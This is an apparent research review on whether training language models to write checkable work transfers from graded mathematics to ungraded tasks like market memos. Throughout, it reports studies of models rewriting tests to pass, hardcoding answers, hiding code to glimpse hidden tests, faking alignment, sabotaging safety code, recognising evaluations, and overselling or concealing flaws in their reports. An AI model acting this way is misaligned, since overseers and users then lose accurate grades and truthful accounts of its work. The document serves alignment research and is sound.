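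A common signal of truth therefore seems to exist, but researchers found it only by including the difficult case in the training. The separation between sycophantic lying and the other types also came partly from developers' own training, since probes carried over between them much better in base models than in chat models. Sycophancy is a particular danger for a memo whose readers hope to enter Brazil, and varied training subjects might not cover it unless someone deliberately included it.

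### When cheating spreads

The best-documented example of a trait carrying over between tasks is an unwelcome one, reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. An older post on the forum LessWrong, *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, described models that learned to exploit flawed supervision on some datasets and then did so on others.

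In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) used a small arithmetic game to trace how this happens. The model has to combine several numbers, using each once, to reach a target. It works with two files, one containing the problem and the other the test. It can find a correct expression, or it can rewrite the test so that anything passes. The reward depended only on whether the test passed, while the researchers checked the arithmetic separately.

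Before reinforcement learning, models imitated about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which had cheated in about 1.2% of them without being asked to. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. Others learned to cheat after first imitating the examples, and two of them eventually cheated on more than 96% of problems. Llama-3.1-8B still did not learn to cheat.

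Khalifa and colleagues then gave the trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval. Among the solutions that passed the visible tests, the share produced by cheating rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the game, models rewrote the test, but on HumanEval they wrote the expected answers to the visible tests into their programs. The researchers conclude that the models had learned a disposition to exploit the grading, not a particular technique.

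Training against cheating also carried over. When the researchers added a penalty for cheating in the arithmetic game, the cheating rate on HumanEval fell from 38% to 15% at the largest penalty. On a second set of programming problems it fell from 14% to 3%. The penalty required no answer key, only a program to detect when the model had altered a file. This is perhaps the most encouraging result for legibility, because penalising cheating on one gradable task reduced it on another that carried no penalty. But both were programming tasks with visible tests, and Khalifa and colleagues leave open whether cheating spreads beyond code.

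Khursheed and colleagues tested a wider gap, from programming to writing. They trained gpt-oss-20b on programming environments that it could cheat, and its rate of cheating on one set of unfamiliar programming tasks rose from 3% to 38%. On short writing tasks with a flawed grading rule, such as a thank-you note scored by counting phrases like "grateful", the rate rose only slightly. The model already cheated often on such tasks, which left less room for an increase, but the difference suggests that much of what it learned about cheating did not carry over beyond code.

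Anthropic's researchers reported a much wider spread in a November 2025 paper on reward hacking in production training. According to a summary by Khalifa and colleagues, Claude models that had learned to cheat on programming benchmarks later pretended to share their trainers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code for safety research, all in settings unrelated to the benchmarks.

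Other experiments found little or no such effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking. The model scored 0% on their main measure of broad misbehaviour, as did a comparison model. However, an internal feature that they associate with a toxic persona was more active, and they suggested that this might be an early warning. Khursheed and colleagues also found that extreme misbehaviour on unrelated questions stayed near zero after their training.

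The disagreement may come partly from how researchers measure spread. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), narrow fine-tuning did produce broad misbehaviour, but small details of the training data had a large effect. At first, a few good examples seemed to erase the misbehaviour almost at once. The researchers later traced most of this to differences in response length. When they made the lengths similar, models went back and forth between good and bad behaviour as the training data changed.

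*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight open models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets and tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. Models with similar overall scores often misbehaved in very different ways. A single score for whether legibility carries over from mathematics to memos could hide similar differences. For example, a model might still show its calculations in a memo but no longer state its assumptions.

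Large commercial models cheat as well. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about tests it was not supposed to see. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

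METR estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Its estimate for this model was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure, 71 hours when attempts with cheating were left out, and more than 270 hours when cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

According to R&D World, OpenAI's documentation for the model acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results." Fabricating a research result is closer to inventing a market figure than tampering with a test is. But neither METR nor OpenAI established that graded training caused the cheating, and METR notes that the wording of its prompts may affect how often the model cheats. The causal evidence comes from the experiments by Khalifa and by Khursheed, which used much smaller models.

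This precedent suggests both a possible benefit and a risk of checkability training. If dispositions learned on graded tasks carry over to other tasks, a habit of writing checkable work might too. But Kirchner's prover spends half its training in the sneaky role. The instructions for that role may keep the behaviour contained, as the style of the request did for gpt-oss-20b. If they do not, the prover could also use its skill at deceiving readers when it writes memos.

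### When honesty spreads

The most striking example of a good trait transferring is in *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025). They wrote 385 school-level questions in 12 subjects and made two short conversations from each, one where the model answers correctly and one where it gives a false answer. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these 770 conversations, which taught it to make mistakes sometimes and to admit them when asked.

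They then gave the model long tasks unrelated to school questions, along with a second objective and instructions to hide it. In one task, it had to book flights for conference visitors while always choosing a particular airline, even at a much higher price. Afterwards the researchers asked whether it had a hidden objective. They scored the replies with F1, which combines the share of hidden objectives the questions revealed with the share of admissions that were genuine. A perfect score is 1. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0 because it always denied having a hidden objective, and the fine-tuned model scored 0.98.

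Under follow-up questioning, the fine-tuned model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its secret aim, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. Giving the model an innocent cover story to use under questioning made no difference in three of the four tasks. The fine-tuned model revealed the least when asked whether its behaviour was harmful. Li and colleagues suspect that earlier training had made it less likely to describe itself in such words.

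This case strongly supports the argument that traits spread. The training used short conversations about facts with known answers, and the change showed up in tasks of 20 to 150 turns with tools and instructions to deceive. That gap is comparable to the one between school mathematics and a market memo. However, although the fine-tuned model became more candid when questioned, it pursued its secret aims as successfully as before.

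This kind of candour can reveal only information the model has. GPT-4.1 could report its secret aim because the aim was written in its instructions. A model that mistakenly concludes, with no intent to deceive, that the three Brazilian firms will keep their prices up has nothing to disclose, and a reader could find the mistake only if the argument itself were checkable. Li's training may have made the model more candid without making its work easier to check.

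*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) raises doubt about what honesty training teaches. It compared models fine-tuned on several honesty datasets with models fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and replies, and the Alpaca models scored high on honesty too. The researchers suspect that ordinary chat training may itself make a model more honest. Li's main comparison was with the original GPT-4.1, so some of the effect in the headline result could have come from fine-tuning in general. An experiment on legibility would also need a control model fine-tuned on ordinary data, since a model could write clearer memos after almost any further training.

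Rules taught in conversation did not always carry over to other tasks. Khursheed and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b "character training", which teaches a model a written set of principles, including "never game an evaluation". The trained models cheated less on the short writing tasks, but when the researchers then rewarded cheating in programming, the models still learned to cheat there. Mixing conversations about the principles into about a quarter of the later training made no difference. A judge model rewarded replies that followed the rule in conversation, but the effect did not extend to writing code.

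Work on faithful reasoning comes closer to legibility, since it also concerns the text a reader sees. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports training a model on mathematics so that its answers depended more on its written reasoning. The researchers then inserted hints with wrong values, which the model had not seen in training. It followed the hints about as often as a model with ordinary training, but its reasoning continued to acknowledge them. So a property of the writing carried over to a new situation, though still within mathematics.

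Results are less consistent across subjects. *CASE* (2026) found that the gains in faithfulness from existing training methods do not transfer reliably between datasets, while its own method transferred better. In part of that method, the researchers hide most of the question when the model answers, so that it has to rely on its reasoning. A developer could impose a similar constraint on a memo without relying on trained behavior to carry over, though this would ensure only that the recommendation followed from the reasoning.

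### Whether the habit would last

Developers usually train models in more than one stage, so a habit of legible writing would have to survive later training. Khursheed and colleagues review mixed evidence on whether trained traits last. Some traits that developers taught through documents or reinforcement learning held up well under later training for other abilities. In other studies, later training or a small proportion of conflicting examples erased the effects of earlier training.

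Their own experiment suggests that the result depends largely on what the later training rewards. After learning to cheat in programming, the models with character training still cheated about half as often as the original model on the short writing tasks, which the programming rewards did not cover. A taught preference for certain cheeses also mostly lasted, but one for American companies often faded, even when the later training did not reward the opposite. The study used one small model, and the researchers ran the character training only once for each set of principles, so these differences could be partly chance.

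A memo-writing model would probably later be trained with a reward model. The scores from the reward models that Roytburg and colleagues examined barely depended on whether a weaker model could use the reasoning, but Wen's experiment suggests that such training can still weaken the habit of writing legibly, as the model learns which wrong answers people accept.

A model can also keep the outward signs of a habit after losing the habit itself. In the experiment that rewarded gpt-oss-20b for behaviour it normally avoids in one style of request, the models with character training learned more slowly but ended up breaking their rules nearly as often as the original model. In 92% of the cases where they broke the rules, their reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training.

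## The case that models are legible only where they can be checked

Checkability training uses only tasks that can be graded, so a model that is clear on those tasks but bluffs in ungraded work, such as market memos, can earn the same reward as one that is clear everywhere. Sceptics about transfer begin with this point and also cite how current models behave on work that nobody grades.

### Two ways of writing, one reward

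A policy is a model's way of responding to each task it might receive. Call the set of gradable tasks in training *G* and the set of tasks without a verifier *U*. Policy *A* writes legibly on every task. Policy *C* gives exactly the same responses as *A* on *G*, but writes less legibly on *U*, which makes its legibility conditional. If *R* is the reward for a response, training raises the average

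$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}\big[R(x, \pi(x))\big]$$

For every task *x* in *G*, *A*(*x*) = *C*(*x*), so the two policies earn the same reward on each task and *J*(*A*) = *J*(*C*). The reward therefore cannot distinguish between them, and neither can the penalty for drifting from the starting model if the developer measures drift only on the training tasks.

Refining the training on *G*, for example with a better verifier or a cleverer sneaky prover, would improve both policies on mathematics without breaking the tie between them. Adding subjects with answer keys moves some tasks from *U* to *G*, which helps with those tasks, but the policies can still differ on the tasks left in *U*. Testing on new mathematics problems would not distinguish the policies either, because *A* and *C* would get identical scores for checkability.

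The argument does not show that a model will learn *C*. Countless policies behave the same way on *G* but differ on *U*, and the reward rules out none of them. The model's behavior on *U* depends on its earlier training and on which solutions learning tends to find, so the simplicity argument for a single habit applies here. The tie in reward is exact only if *C* never mistakes a gradable task for an ungradable one. A model that sometimes makes this mistake loses reward, and it would probably lose most if the training included gradable tasks that look like memos, such as a business case with a known outcome.

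### When developers also reward the memos

Developers often also reward open-ended responses, which can break the tie. In an example with invented numbers, a developer draws 80% of the training tasks from mathematics, where a verifier sets the reward, and 20% from requests for market memos, which a reward model scores between 0 and 1. Policies *A* and *C* both average 0.70 on mathematics. In the memos, *A* labels its forecast of competitors' prices a guess, while *C* presents its forecast as fact. The reward model gives higher scores to polished, confident writing, so *A* averages 0.55 on the memos and *C* averages 0.75. Policy *P* writes with polished confidence on every task and averages 0.50 on mathematics because the verifier rejects more of its work.

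| Policy | Mathematics (80%) | Memos (20%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A*: legible everywhere | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| *C*: legible only on mathematics | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| *P*: polished everywhere | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The mathematics cancels out of the comparison between *A* and *C*. If *p* is the share of open-ended tasks and *M* is a policy's average score from the reward model, then

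$$J(A) - J(C) = p\,(M_A - M_C)$$

which here is 0.2 × (0.55 − 0.75) = −0.04. The share of open-ended tasks affects only the size of the gap, and the reward model's preference decides its direction. If the reward model gave *A*'s memos 0.80, *A* would come out ahead by 0.01.

Policy *C* can also outscore *A* while failing to recognise some mathematics tasks. If it treats a fraction *e* of them as open-ended and averages only 0.50 on that fraction, its overall average is 0.71 − 0.16*e*, which stays above *A*'s until *e* reaches 0.25.

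Real reward models may not have such a strong preference. Those that Roytburg and colleagues examined gave reasoning almost the same score whether or not a weaker model could use it, which would put *A* and *C* close together. But a near tie does not necessarily favour legible work. In the LessWrong discussion *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, one contributor argues that training can choose between two strategies only as far as the grader can distinguish their outputs. On a hard-to-check task, work that only looks successful earns the same reward as work that is successful, and takes less effort. In the memo, a model can invent a reason why competitors will keep their prices up in one sentence, but it would have to do research to find out how they treated earlier entrants. Any pressure towards shorter or quicker work would then favour the invention.

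### Why a memo might be harder to check

A company's model might explain mathematics clearly but write memos whose errors are hard to find. Conditional legibility could produce this pattern in three ways.

The model may have had no incentive to write legible memos. Its memos would then read much as they did before checkability training, and their mistakes would be as likely to make the work look worse as better.

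The reward for open-ended work may instead have favoured convincing memos. The mistakes would then tend to make the work look good, and more training against the same reward model would produce more of them. Roughly this happened in Wen's experiment, where training made wrong programs harder for human evaluators to catch.

Or the model may deliberately take less care or hide the weak points because it has inferred that nobody can check the memo.

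The model may also be bad at market analysis, in which case its memos would be unclear whether or not anyone checked them. The table shows the results we would expect from three experiments under each explanation.

| Explanation | Retrain without the reward for open-ended work | Tell the model that an expert will check the memo | Ask for a list of weak premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive to be legible | Little change | Little change | A useful list |
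| Reward favours convincing work | Plainer memos | Little change | A list that plays down the worst problems |
| Deliberate difference when unchecked | Little change | Much clearer memos | Depends on whether the model expects anyone to check the list |
| Lack of skill | Little change | Little change | A list that misses the weak premises |

Telling a model that an expert will check its memo also hints that it should be careful, so an experiment that does this would need a comparison group in which the model is only asked to be careful. Even a large difference between the groups would not prove that the model acted deliberately. Training could have taught it to use one style for prompts that mention experts and another for the rest, without it reasoning about who will check its work. Evidence of deliberation would have to come from the model's written reasoning or its internal activity.

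### Recognising a test

Conditional legibility requires a model to respond differently to tasks that a grader will score than to tasks that no grader will score. Researchers have mostly studied a related ability called evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing or grading it.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions about whether the conversation was a test. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well on one model could work poorly on another. A transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test. The researchers summarise the scores with AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one. Guessing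 gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

The models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Part of the signal came from writing style rather than the situation. Every model judged real conversations to be more natural when Claude had written the replies, and which model wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in scores. The researchers partly corrected for this.

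The models in that study answered a direct question, but some models raise the possibility of a test without being asked. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite a 2026 study in which OpenAI's o3 began to reason about the test itself during training aimed only at improving its capabilities. Models probably recognise tests more often than they mention them. Those that do not reason at length mention tests less than 1% of the time, yet they do not obviously behave as though they were unaware of them.

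*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of each of six models to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use, with an AUROC above 0.7. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

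A model can recognise a test without acting differently. Earlier experiments found that some models move towards what they take to be the training objective when they think someone is observing them. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 25 models in which only five differed by more than 1% in how readily they complied with requests, depending on whether they thought they were observed. It also cites a 2026 finding that voicing awareness of a test has a limited effect on behaviour.

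These studies measure whether a model can tell a test from real use, not whether it can tell a task with an answer key from one without. The second distinction is probably easier, because a request for a memo looks very different from a problem that asks for a number in a box. The two distinctions also don't always match, since a researcher can test a model with an open-ended request and an ordinary user can ask for help with a sum.

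Suppose a model writes carefully when a request looks like a test and carelessly otherwise. If researchers asked it for a hundred market memos and had experts grade them, the experts would find clear, checkable work, but the appliance company would still receive careless memos. The experiment would overestimate how much legibility had carried over.

### Work that nobody grades

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research describes using models on hard-to-check work. He mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often running them unsupervised for long periods on very difficult tasks. He reports that they often oversold their work, played down problems, and claimed to have finished when they clearly had not. This happened most on large or difficult tasks and on tasks that a program could not easily check.

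The models tended to skip tricky parts of a task when a reader couldn't immediately see whether they had done them. Their reports often listed many accomplishments, sometimes with check marks, strongly implying that the job was complete. Greenblatt says he almost never saw a model volunteer that it was unsure whether it had done a good job.

Greenblatt asked a model to build a set of questions that each required several steps of reasoning. The questions in its first version gave away the answer to an intermediate step. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it identified the flaw at once. In another case, a model that was merging several solutions did not clearly tell him that one scored well only because it cheated. When he asked, it said so immediately.

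Having a second copy of the model review the work helped, but the first copy's write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer that the work was better than it was. Reviewers' ratings could be surprisingly weakly related to real progress, partly because runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better. Greenblatt targeted the problems he saw with specific instructions and extra reviews, which he estimates resolved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another.

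His explanations cover all three routes to conditional legibility. He blames the overselling mainly on poor incentives, because developers grade hard-to-check tasks badly during training. He thinks models barely try on the tasks that are hardest to check, such as conceptual questions and writing, for partly separate reasons. He doubts that the models are deceiving anyone on purpose, and suspects they learned habits and rationalisations that earned reward in training.

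A contributor to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described a small experiment that supports the incentive explanation. A model played a game of linking words through common phrases, and a reward model judged the result. Reinforcement learning trained the model to claim emphatically that its phrases were very common, even when they were not. It usually did not mention this trick in its reasoning, so someone reading the reasoning would probably have missed it.

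Greenblatt's account is one person's impressions, without counts or a controlled comparison. The tasks he found worst were long and difficult as well as hard to check, so we can't tell from his account which of these factors was responsible. He also found that Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete than Opus 4.5 did, and he attributes most of the improvement to its larger context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. The incomplete work may therefore have had little to do with grading.

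Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on work like his, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. But he thought it very likely that similar problems would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is hardly easier than doing the work. The market memo's forecasts are tasks of this kind.

The same discussion quotes Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, who used Claude to write a theoretical physics paper. He found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors. After several days of corrections, Claude no longer found any mistakes when he asked it to check. Schwartz then asked for a plot with an uncertainty band. Claude left out one source of uncertainty because it made the band too wide, and smoothed the curve. The plot looked great, but Schwartz realised that he would have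 to check every step himself, which he could do because he was an expert in the subject.

In August 2026 Greenblatt ran into a related problem while investigating OpenAI with two METR staff members. They were studying a July breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which many AI agents had worked together. Agents are models that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. The investigators had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The investigators' report also rated the agents' judgment and reliability as significantly worse than those of human researchers. The overconfidence is consistent with a reward for convincing work, but the unclear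 writing is less so, since such a reward should produce fluent text.

### Two rejected research papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested models on research questions with no answer key. They took the questions from two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had worked on those papers to review the results. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a tabular model receives data that differ from the data it was built to handle. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and credits for running experiments.

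David Africa rejected the paper on personas, giving it 2 on a scale from 1 to 6 and 1 out of 4 for clarity, and called it "dense and heavily hedged". Viet Nguyen rejected the paper on tables, giving it 1 overall and 2 for clarity, and found it impossible to tell quickly which parts mattered. The papers received these clarity scores even though the researchers had found the agents' earlier versions inscrutable and asked for a more accessible rewrite.

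The agents were much better at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed problems with rented computers and overcame every technical obstacle except one software bug. It is usually obvious when code is broken but not when a dataset is badly chosen, so the contrast fits the view that models work well where they get reliable feedback. But both papers also ran onto a tenth page when the conference allowed nine, a mistake that is very easy to check for.

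Deliberate carelessness on unchecked work is an unlikely explanation for these results, because the researchers told the agents that they would be evaluated and gave them the conference's criteria. The agents also gave up their initial marketable claims when the experiments did not support them, so they did not show the polished confidence of policy *C*. The researchers looked through the agents' code and logs and found no significant attempt to misrepresent results. They found five cases in which a helper agent invented or misreported a result, but the main agent, which was told to double-check such work, caught all five.

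The dense prose may have come partly from the agents' attempts to satisfy a reviewer. Each agent could send drafts to other AI models for review, and these reviewers never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but did not change the research. One automated review of the personas paper criticized a 40-line block of hedging that argued with hypothetical reviewers. Readers had to get through it to learn what the agent had found. So writing for a strict reviewer may produce text as hard to use as writing for a flattering one.

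Kirgis and colleagues could not determine how good the automated reviewers were. The reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but mixed the most serious ones with minor complaints. Both papers were poor, so the reviewers might have rejected good ones too.

The study covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Several members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and acknowledge that this could have affected the design and their interpretation. A further run on the question about tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced most of the failures. The study did not measure how clearly the same agents write about gradable problems, so it cannot show that their writing was worse because nobody could grade it.

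### Lack of skill

Models may write unclear memos because, like people, they write less clearly about subjects they don't understand. Similarly, in Kirchner's experiment on mathematics, people had the most trouble checking solutions to problems that the model could not reliably solve. Developers also train models heavily on gradable tasks, so models tend to be more skilled at them. A study that compares gradable and ungradable work will therefore find a difference in legibility even if models never treat ungraded work differently.

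Some evidence from Kirgis and colleagues suggests that writing quality can vary for reasons other than whether a model's work can be checked. In trial runs, the agents did not use extended reasoning, and their papers were much worse written. The task and the prospect of a grade were the same, so the difference depended on how much thinking the model did. The co-authors disagreed about whether the main failures came from a lack of creativity, poor judgment or a tendency to get stuck on an early idea, but none of these requires a model to notice whether anyone is checking.

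Greenblatt's examples are harder to explain this way. A model that names a flaw as soon as someone asks about it could have recognised the flaw earlier, so something other than ignorance kept it out of the report. However, Greenblatt notes that models sometimes take a request to look for issues as a sign that he has found one. Once, when nothing was wrong, a model repeatedly asked him where the issue was. Admitting a flaw when asked is therefore good evidence that the model can find it, but weaker evidence that the model had already noticed it.

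An AI lab employee who replied to Greenblatt on LessWrong thought the failures were real but saw no sign of strategy. The employee believed that current models do not work out how training will reward them and act accordingly, and that they usually admit mistakes when asked directly. Greenblatt agreed that models usually admit mistakes, but he was less sure about the claim on training, because he thinks some OpenAI models, perhaps older ones, have reasoned fairly consistently about what a grader would reward.

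### Little control over written reasoning

A model that chose to be legible only for a checker would have to control how it writes. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, a March 2026 OpenAI study by Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, tested models on 14,076 tasks from existing benchmarks and found that they seldom managed to follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding a word. This also counts against the idea that models deliberately vary their legibility.

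OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports that the current frontier models in the study succeeded at controlling their chains of thought between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. The 36.1% that The Decoder reported is probably for an older model, since a co-author mentions Claude 3.7 Sonnet as unusually good at controlling its reasoning. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, and models had less control when they reasoned for longer.

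Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the success rate by at most 4 percentage points. The researchers then used an automated search to find prompts that would give models more control. These prompts worked on the instructions used in the search but carried over poorly to new ones, such as leaving out the spaces between words.

These results make it less likely that current models shape their reasoning to suit an overseer, but they are much weaker evidence about memos. A reader of the market memo sees the final answer, which the same models could control far more easily than their reasoning.

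A model can also be conditionally legible without being able to change its reasoning on request, which is the ability the study measured. Policy *C* is a habit formed in training, and a person who cannot change her handwriting on request may still write more neatly in examinations than in her diary.

OpenAI acknowledges that its tests are only a proxy for how a model would behave if it were trying to avoid a monitor, and that nobody yet understands why control is so low. In the discussion of the study, one reader was more worried about a model steering its reasoning towards reasonable-sounding excuses for what it is about to do than about one avoiding forbidden words. Yueh-Han Chen, the study's first author, replied that this would probably take more effort than avoiding a word, but that it would need to be tested.

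## Training signals for work that cannot be graded

A developer who doubts that legible writing will carry over from mathematics can try to reward it directly in the new domain. A judge can score the market memo against a checklist or rank it against other memos, and a program can count how often the model reaches the same conclusion. Whether these signals can replace transfer depends on what they reward. Ideally, a memo would lose reward whenever it contained an error that its reader would miss. If the score instead rises when a memo looks careful, training will produce memos that are more convincing but no easier to check.

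### Checklists as rewards

A rubric is a checklist of what a good response should contain, with a weight for each item. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics into a reward for reinforcement learning. For each prompt, a strong model wrote a rubric, usually with seven or eight items. Another model, the judge, then marked the trained model's response. In the simpler of two versions, the judge decides whether the response meets each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items met:

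$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here *w_j* is the weight of item *j*, and *c_j* is 1 if response *y* to prompt *x* meets the item and 0 if it does not. If the only item is "the answer matches the known one", this is RLVR.

One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 units, but a safe first dose is about 150. The rubric has seven items, including using the formula, recommending about 150 units, explaining why the first dose is only partial, and showing the steps of the calculation. The item for showing steps rewards work that a reader can check. But with the weights in this version, a response that recommended the wrong dose and met the other six items would still earn 81% of the full reward.

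Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. In the version that worked best, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave a single grade from 1 to 10. Compared with training on a judge's grade without a rubric, this raised scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and by up to 7% on hard science questions. A smaller experiment on HealthBench varied the information the judge received during training.

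| What the judge had besides the prompt and response | Score of the trained model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The checklist helped a lot even without a reference answer. Giving the model a reference answer added another 3.9 points and made its rubrics about as useful as those written by people. A developer who wants rubrics for market memos has no reference answers, so the 32.0% achieved without them is the more relevant figure.

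Gunjal and colleagues also tested the judges, which comes closer to measuring checkability. They took answers that medical practitioners had approved, made an altered version of each, and had judges of different sizes score both. Every judge picked the approved answer more often when given a rubric, and the smallest judges gained most. A rubric can therefore help a weaker checker by giving it better instructions, but the experiment did not test whether the trained model's own writing became easier to check.

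For mathematics, developers can use a rubric and an answer key together. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that penalises spurious steps in mathematical reasoning that a right-or-wrong reward would not penalise. A memo has no answer key, so a rubric would also have to check whether the memo's conclusions are correct.

### A planted error that the rubric misses

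Completeness and soundness apply to a rubric grader as they do to any other verifier. Suppose a model must summarise an invented study of blender prices in which sixty shops cut their price and sixty did not. Over three months, sales rose 12% in the first group and 4% in the second. Managers chose mostly busy shops for the price cuts, so the 8-point gap may have little to do with price.

The table shows a rubric for the summary, with Gunjal's weights for essential (1.0), important (0.7) and optional (0.3) items, and the marks for three summaries. The full summary is accurate. The sneaky one is identical except that it claims the shops were chosen at random. The short one, written by an expert, leaves out routine detail but warns that the managers chose the shops.

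| Rubric item | Weight | Full summary | Sneaky summary | Expert's short summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports sales growth in both groups | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| States the gap of 8 points | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the number of shops and the length of the study | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shows how to calculate the gap | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mentions a limitation | 0.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
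| Score | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

A grader that accepts scores of 0.8 or more is unsound because it accepts the sneaky summary, whose false claim would lead a reader to attribute the whole gap to the price cut. It is also incomplete because it rejects the expert's accurate summary, the only one of the three that must contain the warning. In training, the model would receive as much reward for the false claim as for the truth, and more for routine detail than for the warning.

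A better judge would give the same marks, because this one marked every item correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) calls this a rubric-design limitation and separates it from verifier failure, in which the judge credits an item that a stronger judge would reject. If the summary reported growth of 12% and 9% and the judge ticked the first item anyway, that would be verifier failure, and a stronger judge with a copy of the study could fix it. The paper also reports cases in which even strong judges with a rubric favoured responses that judges without one rated worse overall.

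Adding items to the rubric is of limited help. The sneaky summary would satisfy "explains how the shops were chosen" with a false explanation. The item "states that the managers chose the shops" would catch the error, but only someone who already knew the fact would write it. An item such as "contains no false statement" catches the error only if the judge can find it unaided, so the checklist adds nothing. In Gunjal's experiments, a fixed list of generic items of this kind did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. Those rubrics also included "pitfall" items that name likely mistakes, but leaving these out made no difference to the score (37.2% either way). The researchers suspect that models have difficulty predicting which mistakes matter, and a sneaky prover looks for the mistakes that the rubric's author did not foresee.

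Someone could at least check a summary against the study it describes, but a memo's forecast has no such source, so the person writing the rubric often cannot know which item is missing.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

A rubric is also a fixed target, so a model trained against it for long enough can learn to score well without improving. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a paper from the data company Scale AI, measured this by scoring the model every 20 training steps with two judges, the one that supplied the reward and a stronger model from a different family. On two pairs of benchmarks, the training judge's score kept rising after the stronger judge's score had peaked.

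Scale Labs' September 2026 summary describes this as "true quality" declining, but the measure of quality is the stronger judge's score. That score can expose weaknesses in the training judge that the stronger judge doesn't share, but it would not expose a mistake that both miss.

The proposed fix is to hide about 30% or 50% of the rubric's items at random at each training step, so that the model cannot rely on any particular item counting. Every response to a given prompt has the same items hidden, which keeps comparisons among those responses fair. In models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, this reduced the gap between the two judges without measurably reducing performance in the training domain. It also kept the model's outputs varied, whereas ordinary rubric training ended in repetitive, template-like text.

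Another group's test of the same idea gave mixed results. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write stories while randomly dropping rubric items. Dropping items raised the model's win rate against the untrained model from 57.5% to 65.7% on one fiction benchmark, but lowered it from 61.1% to 55.4% on another. Neither version could help with the blender summary, because randomly dropping items cannot add one the rubric never had.

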